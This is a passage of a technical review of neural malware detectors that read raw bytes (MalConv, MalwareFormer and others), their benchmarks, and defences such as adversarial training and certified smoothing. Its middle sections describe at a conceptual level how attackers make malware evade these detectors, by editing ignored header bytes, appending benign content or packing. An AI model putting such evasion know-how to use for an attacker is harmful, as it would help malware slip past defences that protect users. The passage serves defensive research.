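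The researchers gave more weight to the public set because its files came from a different source than the training data. MalConv did well there and improved with more training files, while the n-gram model got worse. On the company set, which was meant to resemble the files on real computers, n-grams had higher accuracy with both training sets. They also had a higher ROC AUC with 400,000 training files, but MalConv's was higher with 2 million.

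None of these results is close to what a product needs. A balanced accuracy of 90.9% means the error rates on benign files and on malware average about 9%, and the paper doesn't report how much malware MalConv would catch at a false positive rate of 1% or less. The two test sets also measure how well the detector handles files from another source, not how well it handles files from a later year.

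Training on the 400,000 files took about a week on a machine with eight graphics processors. The researchers ran ten epochs, or full passes through the files, and each took 16.75 hours. Training on the 2 million files took a month on the same machine.

The paper puts the size of the network at 134,632 parameters (adjustable numbers), which doesn't fit the design it describes. Each filter has 4,000 weights and one constant, and there are two sets of 128 filters:

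$$2 \times 128 \times (500 \times 8 + 1) = 1{,}024{,}256$$

The embedding table adds 257 × 8 = 2,056 parameters, and the final layers add some more. *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection* (Raff, Fleshman and colleagues, 2020), a later paper by some of the same researchers, also puts the original network at about 1 million parameters. The smaller figure is probably a mistake. The MalConv paper suggests that the network learned within three epochs partly because it is small, and that explanation is weaker if the network is nearly eight times as large.

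### Deeper networks on shorter inputs

Later designers could add layers if they read less of each file. In 2018, Krčál, Švec and colleagues, in *Deep Convolutional Malware Classifiers Can Learn from Raw Executables and Labels Only*, trained a network on 20 million programs of up to half a megabyte. It performed nearly as well as the hand-crafted features used at Avast, the antivirus company where they worked. However, they left out packed programs, which are the hardest for a static detector to read.

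The Avast network has four convolutional layers with much narrower filters than MalConv's, a fixed code for each byte instead of a learned embedding, and average pooling at the end. Replacing average pooling with max pooling made the network about 20% worse, whereas MalConv worked better with max pooling. File size may explain the difference, because averaging dilutes a single informative window less in a short file.

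Raff and colleagues later trained the Avast design on whole files from the 2018 EMBER data, and it scored 85.8%, against 91.1% for MalConv. But to save memory, they had replaced average pooling, the part of the design that mattered most, with max pooling. They argue that average pooling couldn't have closed the gap, since a 20% improvement on 85.8% would exceed 100%. This only shows that the 20% figure doesn't carry over to their data, so average pooling might still have helped.

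In *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification*, Coull and Gardner (2019) studied a network at the security company FireEye that reads the first 100 kilobytes of a file. It maps each byte to an embedding of ten numbers, then applies five convolutional layers, each followed by pooling. The filters in the first layer cover 11 bytes and move one byte at a time, so they can respond to a short string or a few instructions anywhere in the input. The later layers combine these responses into larger patterns.

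They trained three versions and tested them on 16.55 million files from June to August 2018. Half of the files were malicious, and all were newer than the training data.

| Training data | Malware in training data | F1 | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.27 million files, July to November 2016 | 50% | 0.943 | 0.98 |
| 15.62 million files, July 2015 to July 2017 | 20% | 0.919 | 0.96 |
| The same 15.62 million, with dropout | 20% | 0.869 | 0.87 |

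Dropout switches off random units during training to prevent memorising. Dropout and larger training sets normally help a network on new data, but here the version trained on the smallest and oldest dataset did best. Coull and Gardner found that the other two versions had learned more general features, and suggest that a bias towards signs of malware is useful in this task. The smallest dataset also had the same share of malware as the test set, which could explain some of the difference in F1 but probably not the fall in ROC AUC, which does not depend on a threshold.

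The best version had no training files from the 18 months before the test period, yet it ranked 98% of pairs correctly. That is encouraging for byte-level detectors, but without a detector that uses hand-crafted features and was trained on the same files, it is hard to tell whether the result comes from learning on raw bytes or from an easy test.

### Whole files with constant memory

MalConv needed 128 gigabytes of graphics memory to train on 256 files at a time, and it read only the first 2 megabytes of each. Anything after that point had no effect on the score, so attackers could hide malicious code there. In the 2018 EMBER data, 14.2% of files are longer than 2 megabytes.

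The 2020 redesign, usually called MalConv2, removes the limit on file size by exploiting max pooling. Only the winning window of each filter affects the score, so training doesn't require storing the results for the others. The software first runs the network over the file in pieces, recording only which window wins for each filter. It then copies the winning windows into a short new sequence and runs the network again on that sequence alone, keeping what it needs to compute the corrections to the network's weights. With 128 filters and windows of 512 bytes, the new sequence is at most 65,536 bytes long, however large the file.

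The next table shows the effect on the EMBER files, including that of a second change, which the researchers call global channel gating.

| Network | Reads | Memory | Time per epoch | Accuracy | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MalConv | First 2 MB | 128 GB | 21 h 29 min | 91.27% | 0.972 |
| MalConv, constant memory | Whole file | 1.1 GB | 1 h 10 min | 91.14% | 0.973 |
| With global channel gating | Whole file | 2.2 GB | 4 h 5 min | 93.29% | 0.980 |

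Reading the whole file barely changed accuracy, so the first 2 megabytes of these programs evidently contained most of what MalConv could use. The method's benefits are that it uses fewer computing resources and stops attackers from hiding malicious code from the network by placing it after that point.

Global channel gating addresses a different weakness. In MalConv, each filter's response depends on a single window, so the network has trouble learning that one part of a file changes the meaning of another. Code that encrypts data is suspicious in a program that also works through the user's files, and much less so in one that never opens any. MalConv2 therefore contains two networks. The first reads the whole file and summarises it in a list of numbers $\bar g$, the context. The second reads the file again and uses the context to turn its response $x_t$ to each window up or down:

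$$\text{GCG}(x_t, \bar g) = x_t \cdot \sigma\!\left(x_t^{\top} \tanh(W^{\top} \bar g)\right)$$

The matrix $W$ is learned, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. In one malicious file, ten filters picked out the functions for internet access after the gate was added, while none had before. The gate raised accuracy by about two percentage points, but the ROC AUC of 0.980 was still below the 0.996 that hand-crafted features reached on the same data.

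Once memory was no longer the obstacle, Raff and colleagues tested networks of up to six layers, and no deeper version beat a single layer. A search over 100 combinations of settings for the standard MalConv found none better than the original. The network classified at least 99.9% of its training files correctly, so it had almost no errors left to learn from, but it got about 9% of the test files wrong. More varied training data might reduce those test errors, but a larger network would not.

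### MalwareFormer

The most recent design in this line replaces convolution with attention. For each position in the input, attention computes how relevant the other positions are and draws information from them. Transformers, the networks built on attention, underlie modern language models. The computation they need normally grows with the square of the input's length, and in 2020 every form of attention that the MalConv2 researchers considered would have taken at least a century per epoch on whole programs.

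MalwareFormer, the detector in *Bytes to Threats* (Eljamal and Hendawi, 2026), reads only the first 50,000 bytes of a file. It builds on ByteFormer, a transformer that other researchers had trained on the bytes of image files. A convolution first shortens the sequence. Twelve attention layers then compare positions within limited windows, and six of them also merge neighbouring positions. The network averages the remaining positions and computes a score. Training was faster when it started from the image-trained weights than from random ones. The researchers suggest this is because programs and image files both contain headers, compressed blocks and padding.

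They used 201,549 Windows programs, and kept 30,233 of them for testing. All three networks in the comparison read the first 50,000 bytes.

| Network | Accuracy | False positive rate | Malware missed | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalwareFormer | 98.35% | 1.94% | 1.42% | 0.9961 |
| Avast network | 97.98% | 2.46% | 1.69% | 0.9968 |
| MalConv | 95.71% | 3.56% | 4.84% | 0.9914 |

MalwareFormer's lead over the Avast network is small. In a separate comparison of input lengths, MalwareFormer scored 98.13%, also with 50,000 bytes, so its two results for the same set-up differ by more than half of that lead. The Avast network also has the higher ROC AUC. MalConv was at a disadvantage because 50,000 bytes give each of its filters only about 100 windows, and MalConv was designed for 4,000.

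MalwareFormer has a serious weakness on high-entropy files that is not apparent from its overall false positive rate. Eljamal and Hendawi grouped the test files by the entropy of the bytes that the network read. In the group with an entropy between 7 and 8, which consists largely of packed or encrypted content, the network missed only 0.08% of the malware but wrongly flagged 14.24% of the benign files. Accuracy in this group was still 99.06% because nearly all of its 5,011 files were malicious. The published rates imply about 300 benign files and 43 false alarms. With so few benign examples, the network evidently learned to treat high entropy as a sign of malware. Detectors with hand-crafted features learn the same shortcut from packed files. These false alarms would matter far more on an ordinary computer, where compressed installers are common and malware is rare.

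Eljamal and Hendawi conclude that their approach eliminates the need for hand-crafted features, but they compared MalwareFormer only with two other byte-level networks. A GBDT trained on EMBER vectors from the same files might have beaten all three. They also do not describe a time-ordered split, so the test files may include close relatives of the malware in the training set.

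## How byte-level detectors are evaded

MalwareFormer learned to treat high entropy as a sign of malware without a hand-written entropy feature. A network that reads raw bytes learns its features during training, but those features still rely on correlations between the contents of the training files and their labels. Attackers can weaken the evidence in a file the same way they do against hand-crafted features, by removing content typical of malware or adding content typical of benign software.

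Windows ignores many of the bytes in a PE file, such as those in the gaps between sections, but a byte-level detector takes them as input. An attacker can therefore affect the detector's score by changing these bytes.

The remaining bytes are harder to change. Park and Yener (2020), in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*, point out that changing one byte of code can break a program, whereas a picture with slightly altered pixels is still a valid picture. They add that many published attacks produce only a feature vector that would evade detection, and there may be no working program with that vector. This obstacle protects detectors with hand-crafted features more than byte-level ones. A byte-level detector reads the file itself, so an attacker who finds a useful change in a region that Windows ignores already has a working program.

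### Attackers who know nothing about the detector

The early evidence favoured byte-level detectors. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* compared two of them, MalConv and a classifier that uses a million byte n-grams, against four unnamed commercial antivirus products. The two models trained on about 2 million files. The simulated attacker did not know how any of the detectors worked.

One test made up to ten small changes, such as renaming a section or adding an unused import, to each of 1,000 malicious files without changing what the program did. Only 3 files evaded the n-gram model and 20 evaded MalConv, while between 130 and 783 evaded each of the products. More files evaded the products as changes were added, but no more evaded the n-gram model after the third change or MalConv after the fourth.

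Part of this gap probably comes from the thresholds. The two models wrongly flagged 8% to 9% of benign files, and the products 0.6% to about 6%. A detector with a lower threshold is harder to evade because a malicious file's score has further to fall. But thresholds can't explain the whole gap, since the product that 783 files evaded wrongly flagged 5.7% of benign files, nearly as many as the models.

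In another test, the researchers searched each file for the small region that mattered most to the n-gram model. They overwrote it with random bytes or with bytes from benign training files, then ran all six detectors on the modified files. The region was at most 2,048 bytes long and averaged less than 0.5% of the file. Only 0.13% of 40,000 malicious files evaded the n-gram model this way, and MalConv's accuracy hardly changed either. The products' accuracy fell more, probably because a signature depends on one specific pattern, while the models draw on evidence from throughout the file.

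The result is weaker for MalConv than for the n-gram model because the search targeted only the n-gram model's weaknesses. The researchers also didn't check whether the overwritten files still worked.

### Malicious code inside benign programs

The same researchers also started from benign programs, using a tool that adds malicious code to a program and builds most of that code from instructions the program already contains. The tool worked on 13,560 of their benign files.

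| Detector | Flagged before the code was added | Flagged afterwards | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte n-grams | 14.9% | 15.3% | +0.4 |
| MalConv | 17.6% | 18.8% | +1.2 |
| Product 1 | 0.7% | 1.3% | +0.6 |
| Product 2 | 1.3% | 1.2% | −0.1 |
| Product 3 | 2.1% | 0.7% | −1.4 |
| Product 4 | 10.8% | 32.9% | +22.1 |

MalConv flagged 18.8% of the infected programs, but it had already flagged nearly all of those before they were infected. Only the fourth product responded to the malicious code, and the researchers suspect that its makers had prepared for this particular tool.

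They ran the tool on their training files to test whether a byte model could not detect the added code or had just not been trained on enough of it. This gave them 235,865 infected programs. They trained a new n-gram model to tell infected programs from others, and it was right 97.6% of the time. The infection therefore leaves traces in the bytes, but the original models were trained on too few examples to learn them.

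The 97.6% is for recognising one tool's output, which is easier than recognising malware. The paper warns that training on such files may not help against other techniques. It also acknowledges that traditional antivirus companies have an advantage here, since an analyst can quickly write a signature for a new attack, while training a model may have to wait until there are enough examples.

### Attackers with a copy of the network

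Later attacks did much better against MalConv because they were designed for it. A neural network's score changes smoothly with its internal numbers, so an attacker with a copy of the network can calculate which changes to a file would lower the score. Demetrio, Coull and colleagues compared several such attacks on MalConv and on versions of the FireEye network, which reads the first 100 kilobytes of a file, in *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020). They set every detector's threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%. Their test set had only 104 malicious files.

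Changing 58 bytes that Windows ignores in the DOS header made MalConv worse at detecting malware but had little effect on the other networks. The researchers conclude that MalConv relies heavily on the header and gives little weight to the rest of the file. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* tested only models that use raw bytes, on the grounds that header fields are too easy to change. This finding undercuts that reason, since MalConv learned to use the header from raw bytes.

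Global max pooling creates another weakness. It discards the position of each response in the file, so content that an attacker adds can count as much as the program's own.

Suppose a simplified MalConv has one filter that responds to malicious code and another that responds to something common in benign software. The final layer multiplies the first filter's maximum activation by 1.2, subtracts 0.8 times the second's, and applies the logistic function to get a score.

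| File | Malicious filter | Benign filter | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original malware | 5 | 1 | 5.2 | 0.995 |
| With some benign content added | 5 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.988 |
| With content that strongly excites the benign filter | 5 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.77 |

The malicious code still produces the same response of 5. Whether the file evades detection depends on the threshold. At 0.5, the detector catches all three versions. But Demetrio and colleagues had to set MalConv's threshold at 0.99 to keep false alarms at 0.1%, and at that level even the second file evades detection. This helps explain why their results differ from the earlier ones, where MalConv could use a lenient threshold. A non-negative MalConv blocks this attack because it has no negative weights through which added content could lower the score.

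Several layers of the FireEye network preserve information about where content is in the file, so adding content is less useful to an attacker, but moving existing content is more effective. The most effective attacks moved the real header fields or the first section to places in the file where the network had not learned to expect them. On average, they altered an amount of data equal to about 2% of what the network reads.

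Reading less of the file had a similar trade-off. Adding content to the end of a program was quite effective at evading MalConv, which read the first megabyte in this experiment. It often had no effect on the FireEye network, because the added content fell beyond the first 100 kilobytes, which is all that network reads. But the network also misses any malicious code beyond that point.

Attackers with full knowledge of the FireEye network evaded versions trained on 16.3 million files more easily than versions trained on the much smaller EMBER dataset. Ponte and colleagues test Windows detectors for more than accuracy partly because some detectors fail when a few bytes change.

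Demetrio and colleagues suggest that a defender can undo some of these changes before classification, for example by deleting the bytes in the DOS header that Windows ignores or by moving displaced sections back. This would work against the attacks they describe, but someone who knows the file format has to write the cleaning code and extend it when a new attack appears, which is the kind of work that learning from raw bytes was meant to make unnecessary.

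### Do these attacks work on hand-crafted features?

An attacker without a copy of the target detector can design changes against another detector and try them on the target. This sometimes worked between byte-level networks, especially when the attack moved content. None of the transferred attacks worked against a GBDT with 2,381 EMBER features. Only a minority of these features, such as the byte histograms, respond to small changes in arbitrary bytes. The rest describe properties such as imports and sections, which the attacks mostly did not change.

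The GBDT also withstood direct attacks in which the attacker could submit 3,000 modified versions of a file and see the score for each. Decision trees have no gradient for an attacker to follow, so these attacks had to rely on trial and error.

One kind of attack, adding content copied from benign programs, did work against the GBDT. In an earlier experiment by members of the same team, it cut the GBDT's detection rate to below 20% and evaded 12 of the antivirus products on VirusTotal. Random-looking bytes have little effect on string or section features, but real content from benign software makes those features look more like a benign program's. Cylance's model failed for the same reason. Demetrio and colleagues found that this attack also worked on MalConv, but not on the FireEye networks, because the added content lay beyond the part of the file those networks take as input.

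The GBDT was harder to evade with small, arbitrary changes, but both kinds of detector were vulnerable to large amounts of content copied from other files. The evidence for the GBDT's advantage is weaker than it looks, because attackers can calculate which changes will help them evade a neural network but can only guess with decision trees.

### Packing hides content from both kinds

All of the attacks so far leave most of the malicious program readable. Packing hides most of it, whether the detector reads bytes or features. The UPX experiment in *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, which cut MalConv's accuracy on benign files from 90.7% to 68.1%, also included the four products:

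| Detector | Benign files wrongly flagged, unpacked | Benign files wrongly flagged, packed | Malware missed, unpacked | Malware missed, packed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte n-grams | 7.9% | 25.2% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| MalConv | 9.3% | 31.9% | 2.8% | 7.8% |
| Product 1 | 5.7% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 39.2% |
| Product 2 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 35.1% | 43.5% |
| Product 3 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 19.5% | 42.4% |
| Product 4 | 6.2% | 6.6% | 8.1% | 4.8% |

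The models failed mostly by raising false alarms, while three of the products failed mostly by missing malware. The fourth product evidently unpacks UPX files before it scans them. That works for UPX, but malware authors often write their own packers.

Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues studied packing in much more depth in *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (2020). In three years of files from a security company's customers, about 75% of the malware was packed, but so were up to half of the benign files. The researchers packed a large collection of benign and malicious programs with nine packers and trained classifiers on the results. They report figures for a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) using hand-crafted features and n-grams, and MalConv led to similar findings.

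Researchers first used training sets in which a file's packer indicated whether the file was malicious. In one, four packers were used for all the benign files and the other five for all the malicious ones. When the classifier was tested on files with the packers swapped, its accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.6%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so it had learned to recognise the packers and almost nothing about whether files were malicious.

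The classifier did surprisingly well when its training set was balanced, with both benign and malicious files from every packer. When it was trained and tested on one packer at a time, it wrongly flagged 4% to 10% of benign files and missed 3% to 9% of the malware. Packers leave some of the original file in place, such as the headers of embedded resources or a few imports. These remnants correlate with the labels, but they don't show what the program does.

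A classifier trained on some packers may not work well on others. In one study, each of nine packers was left out of the training set in turn and used for testing. The false positive rate stayed below 18% for six of them but was 44%, 47% and 83% for the other three. A classifier trained on all nine missed about 42% of the packed malware that a security company had collected from real users.

The researchers also wrote a packer that encrypts the entire program. The classifier still reached 73% accuracy, but only because the benign programs in the collection tended to be larger. When the researchers removed file size and entropy and chose the other features from a balanced set of encrypted files, accuracy fell to 50%. A neural network that reads the bytes can't do better, because well-encrypted data looks the same whatever it contains.

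Aghakhani and colleagues also submitted packed files to VirusTotal in February 2019 and recorded the verdicts of six commercial detectors that use machine learning on static features. Depending on the packer and the product, the detectors flagged 67% to 92% of the benign files. The rates for malicious files always differed by less than 2 percentage points, so the verdicts were practically useless for telling malicious packed files from benign ones.

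Packing can contaminate training data too. When 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10 were packed, 564 of them were each flagged by more than ten products. A rule that labels a file malicious once five products flag it would mislabel all 564, and any detector trained on those labels would learn to repeat the mistake.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means attacking the detector during training and teaching it to classify the modified files correctly. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to minimise the loss $L$, a measure of how far the score of each file $x$ is from its label $y$. Adversarial training minimises a mixture:

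$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[\lambda \max_{x' \in P(x)} L(f(x',\theta),y) + (1-\lambda)\,L(f(x,\theta),y)\Big]$$

Here $P(x)$ is the set of modified versions of the file that behave the same as the original, and the maximum selects the version the network gets most wrong. The weight $\lambda$, often 0.5, sets how much the modified files count relative to the originals.

The difficult part of adversarial training is finding the version of each file that the detector is most likely to misclassify. Lucas, Pai and colleagues estimated in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* that one pass through their training data would take about 31 years with the existing attack software. They sped up the software, stopped each attack after a few rounds, and spread the work over 13 servers, which cut the time to between one and ten days.

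The next table shows the share of attempts that succeeded in three attacks on MalConv, using 100 malicious files and a detection threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Attack | Ordinary MalConv | Best result after training on the same attack | After training on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving pieces of code within the program | 90% | 5% | 14% |
| Replacing instructions with equivalent ones | 26% | 6% | 13% |
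| Adding bytes at the end of the file | 84% | 30% | 21% |

Training on the attacks lowered accuracy on unmodified files. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, ordinary MalConv caught 96.1% of the malware, and the version trained on all three attacks caught 91.2%. Training on the attack that adds bytes was the most harmful. When the researchers allowed larger additions during training, detection fell to 17% and the network became easier to evade.

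Training on randomly changed files reduced the success of the first attack only from 90% to 78%, and did not reduce the success of the second. The network has to train on changes that exploit its weaknesses. Those weaknesses depend on its current weights, so the attacks have to be run again as training goes on.

Adversarial training does not guarantee resistance to attacks left out of training. Lucas and colleagues tested the network trained on all three attacks against other changes, such as renaming sections. It detected 49% of the modified malware, compared with 23% for ordinary MalConv. The attacks also work only on unpacked 32-bit programs, so the network's resistance to attacks on other kinds of file is largely unknown.

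Some training methods need less computation. One doesn't require the modified training files to still run, but in the 2023 experiments it lowered detection of unmodified malware to 86% and protected less well than training on real attacks. Testing also takes a lot of computation, because every candidate network has to be attacked. Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, use quick approximate measures that can find the most robust detector in a group with about 20% to 50% of the computation.

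### Smoothing certificates

A certificate is a proof that no change of a given size to a particular file can alter the detector's verdict. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) provides certificates for MalConv using randomized smoothing. The method deletes random bytes from many copies of the file, has the network classify each copy, and takes the majority vote as the verdict.

The proof depends on the fact that a changed byte can't influence a copy from which it is missing. Suppose the software deletes each byte with probability $p$, and the attacker changes, inserts or removes $r$ bytes. The probability that random deletion wipes out every trace of the attack is $p^r$, so the attack can change the share of votes by at most $1-p^r$. If $\mu$ is the share of votes for the current verdict and that verdict needs more than half, it is safe as long as

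$$\mu - (1-p^r) \ge \tfrac12, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad r \le \frac{\log(1.5-\mu)}{\log p}$$

If $p$ is 0.995 and 98% of the copies are classified as malware, no change of up to 130 bytes can turn the verdict into "benign". The limit is 101 bytes if 90% of the copies are classified as malware, and only 138 even if all of them are. A higher $p$ would raise the limit, but each copy already keeps only about one byte in 200, and the network can classify such copies only because it was trained on files with bytes deleted in the same way.

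The smoothed MalConv had a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes, meaning that for 91% of the test files the verdict was correct and provably stayed the same under any change of up to 128 bytes. This took about 1,000 runs of the network per file, each on a much shorter input. Checking every possible change would take more than $10^{308}$ runs.

Even within those 128 bytes, the guarantee holds only with high probability, because the software estimates the share of votes from a sample. If the vote is too close, the detector gives no verdict. A certificate also doesn't show that the verdict is correct, so the detector can mistake a new kind of malware for a benign program and still certify the result.

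Certificates are limited mainly by the size of the changes they cover. A certificate for 128 bytes covers the attack on MalConv that alters 58 bytes of the DOS header, but attackers can easily add kilobytes of content to a file, and packing changes nearly the whole file. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reports that many existing attacks change more than 128 bytes. Huang and colleagues can extend the guarantee by counting a whole machine instruction as one change, but they need a disassembler to find where each instruction begins and ends.

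*Towards Certified Malware Detection* smooths MalConv by adding random noise to the eight numbers that represent each byte. When 40% of the bytes in each test file were replaced with random ones, an ordinary MalConv labeled nearly everything as malware and its accuracy fell to 65.5%, while the smoothed version's accuracy fell less. This tests resistance to damage more than resistance to attack, because a program with 40% of its bytes replaced at random would almost never run.

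## Hand-crafted and learned features tested on the same data

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because each team chose its own files, dates and thresholds. Many teams also tested only one kind of detector, as Eljamal and Hendawi did with MalwareFormer. A fair test trains both kinds on the same files and scores them on the same set of later files.

### The 2018 comparison

Anderson and Roth compared hand-crafted and learned features when they released EMBER, a dataset that more than 600 papers have since cited, according to Joyce and colleagues. They trained a GBDT with default settings on the feature vectors of 600,000 labeled programs. They trained MalConv on the raw bytes of the same programs, using its designers' settings except for a smaller batch size. The test set had 100,000 malicious and 100,000 benign files.

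| Detector | ROC AUC | Malware caught at 1% FPR | Malware caught at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDT, EMBER features | 0.9991 | 98.2% | 93.0% |
| MalConv, raw bytes | 0.9982 | 97.3% | 92.2% |

At a 1% false positive rate, the GBDT missed about 1,800 malicious files and MalConv missed about 2,700. The gap was also less than one percentage point at a 0.1% rate. Tuning might have improved either detector by that much, so the result mainly shows that MalConv was no more accurate than the GBDT, despite using more computation.

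The 2017 EMBER test was easy for both approaches. The test files were newer than the training files, but they came from November and December 2017, right after the training period. Anderson and Roth also counted a file as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus products flagged it, and they described the dataset as relatively easy for that reason. The gap between hand-crafted and learned features was wider on the harder 2018 version of EMBER, where even the best version of MalConv2 did clearly worse than a model using hand-crafted features.

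### How EXE-Bench works

Ponte and colleagues designed EXE-Bench, published in July 2026, to show what happens after the first weeks. They trained 30 detectors on the same files:

- One detector uses hand-crafted features. It is a GBDT trained on EMBER vectors.
- Five are neural networks that learn from bytes: MalConv, the Avast network, the FireEye network (which the benchmark calls BBDnn), NGramConv and ResNet18. NGramConv has a single layer of narrow filters and only 17,957 parameters, against about a million for MalConv. ResNet18 is an image-recognition network that receives each program as a greyscale picture of 256 by 256 pixels.
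- The other 24 are smoothed versions of MalConv, NGramConv and the Avast and FireEye networks, using six smoothing methods. Two methods classify many randomly damaged copies of a file, as RS-Del does. The other four split the file into pieces. A majority vote then gives the verdict.

The training data came from the first EMBER dataset, whose files date from 2017 or earlier. Ponte and colleagues retrieved 749,986 of the 800,000 labeled programs and divided them at random. They used about 600,000 for training and split the rest equally between a test set and a validation set, which they used to decide when to stop training. They set each detector's threshold to give a false positive rate of 1%, except for the smoothed versions, which always use the majority vote.

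Each detector gets four scores between 0 and 1, and the overall score is their average. The score for fresh files is the F1 on the test set, which comes from a random split.

**Later files.** For this score, Ponte and colleagues used a collection of programs called Speakeasy, from 2022. They sorted the files by the creation time in the header into ten four-month periods, from January 2019 to April 2022, and averaged the F1 scores, weighting each period by its number of files:

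$$T(f) = \sum_i \frac{|S_i|}{|D|}\, F1_i(f)$$

Here $S_i$ is the set of files from period $i$, and $D$ is the set of all dated files. The detectors keep their original thresholds and are not retrained.

The weighting deliberately differs from the Area Under Time in the original 2019 *TESSERACT* paper, which counts every period equally. Suppose a detector has an F1 of 0 on a period with two files and 0.8 on a period with 100 files. Its Area Under Time is 0.4, although it did well on nearly all the files, while its weighted score is 0.78.

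**Files altered by an attacker.** The attacks started from 5,000 unpacked programs in the test set. The attack software could submit up to 500 altered versions of each program to the detector and saw only its answers. It altered programs by overwriting the DOS header, inserting content after the headers, or adding sections copied from benign programs. The researchers then tested each altered file on the other detectors.

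Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest number of bytes that the attacker may replace or insert, and $D_\varepsilon$ the altered files within that limit. The detection rate at $\varepsilon$ is the share of these files that the detector still flags, and the score is the area under the curve of detection rates, divided by the largest possible area:

$$DR_\varepsilon(f) = \frac{1}{|D_\varepsilon|}\sum_{x' \in D_\varepsilon} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x') = 1\right], \qquad R(f) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} DR_\varepsilon(f)\, d\varepsilon$$

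(The formula in the paper divides by all the altered files, including those beyond the limit. No detector could then reach the stated maximum of 1, so this version is presumably what the researchers mean.)

A detector's speed score is $I(f) = e^{-t}$, where $t$ is the average time in seconds it takes per file on an ordinary processor, including feature extraction.

### Equal on fresh files, far apart on later ones

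The table gives the scores of the GBDT and the five unsmoothed networks.

| Detector | Input | Fresh files | Later files | Under attack | Speed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDT | EMBER vector | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| FireEye network (BBDnn) | First 100 KB | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| MalConv | First 2 MB | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| NGramConv | First 500 KB | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
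| ResNet18 | Greyscale image | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Avast network | First 500 KB | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.45 |

MalConv tied with the GBDT on fresh files, but on later files the GBDT's F1 was 0.21 lower and MalConv's was 0.47 lower. Someone who tested only on fresh files could reasonably choose MalConv to avoid extracting features.

The tie also obscures a difference at lower false positive rates. At a rate of 1%, a detector that caught every malicious file in this test set would still have an F1 of about 0.996 because of false alarms. Scores of 0.99 are so close to that maximum that F1 can no longer separate good detectors. In the curves that Ponte and colleagues plot for lower false positive rates, no network matches the GBDT, which is almost perfect at 0.1%.

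The drop in F1 means a lot of missed malware. A detector that raised no false alarms would catch 64% of the malware at an F1 of 0.78 and 35% at an F1 of 0.52. With false alarms, these shares would be higher, because a detector with lower precision needs higher recall to reach the same F1. Neither detector would be acceptable without an update.

### The choice of weights

The GBDT scores 0.01 higher overall than the FireEye network. The two score nearly the same on fresh files and under attack, but the GBDT is 0.11 ahead on later files and the network is 0.11 ahead on speed.

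The speed scores correspond to about 0.14 seconds per file for the GBDT and 0.02 for the network. The overall ranking therefore gives a difference of about an eighth of a second per file as much weight as a large difference in accuracy on new programs. That weighting might suit a scanner that checks every file on a slow laptop, but probably not a mail server, where a short delay is acceptable. If speed counted for about 30% of the total instead of 25%, with the other three scores weighted equally, the FireEye network would come first.

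Without the speed score, the GBDT's lead grows to about 0.05 and the top three keep their order, but the ranking below them changes a lot. The FireEye network smoothed by random deletion, which is slow because it classifies many copies of each file, moves from 22nd to 4th. Ponte and colleagues offer a public dashboard where users can set their own weights.

### Is the drop due to age?

The 2017 training files, from EMBER, and the later test files, from Speakeasy, differ in source, file type and labeling as well as date. Trizna (2022) collected the Speakeasy files for *Quo Vadis* from one security company's customers, in two rounds three months apart. They are all 32-bit programs, with no libraries, and the company's analysts labeled them by hand and with automated tools. EMBER's files came from VirusTotal, included libraries and were labeled using the votes of antivirus products.

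A change of data source can lower a detector's accuracy even without ageing. In *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026), tree-based classifiers using EMBER features did much worse on ERMDS, a dataset missing from their training. Adding ERMDS to the training files made the classifiers less accurate on a third dataset, SOREL-20M. In EXE-Bench, the F1 scores of the six best detectors on later files rose and fell from one period to the next instead of falling steadily. That pattern fits a mismatch between sources at least as well as it fits ageing.

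Trizna's own detector had a smaller mismatch because it trained on files from the first round as well as on EMBER's. It missed 1.4% of the malware from the first round and 8.3% from the second. So malware from this source seems to change quickly, and age probably explains part of the drop in EXE-Bench too.

The mix of files also makes the F1 scores hard to compare. About 71% of the Speakeasy collection is malware, so a detector that flagged every file would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.71 and an F1 of 0.83, which is higher than the GBDT's 0.78. The files that Ponte and colleagues could date may have a different mix, so 0.83 is only a rough benchmark. Still, an F1 of 0.78 on these files is a weaker result than it sounds. The ranking of the detectors is more trustworthy than their scores, because all of them were tested on the same files.

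### Creation times that cannot be trusted

Ponte and colleagues dated the later files by their creation times because they had no better source of dates. VirusTotal had records of only a third of the files, and it first received 45% of those after Trizna had collected them.

Creation times in Windows files are often wrong. Raff and Kapoor (2026), in *Trouble With Time*, checked those in EMBER2024. They called a time obviously bad if it was zero, before 1995, after 2029, or more than a day after the file first appeared on VirusTotal, or if at least 1,000 files had the same time to the second. In the training set, 24% of the benign files and 45% of the malicious files had obviously bad creation times.

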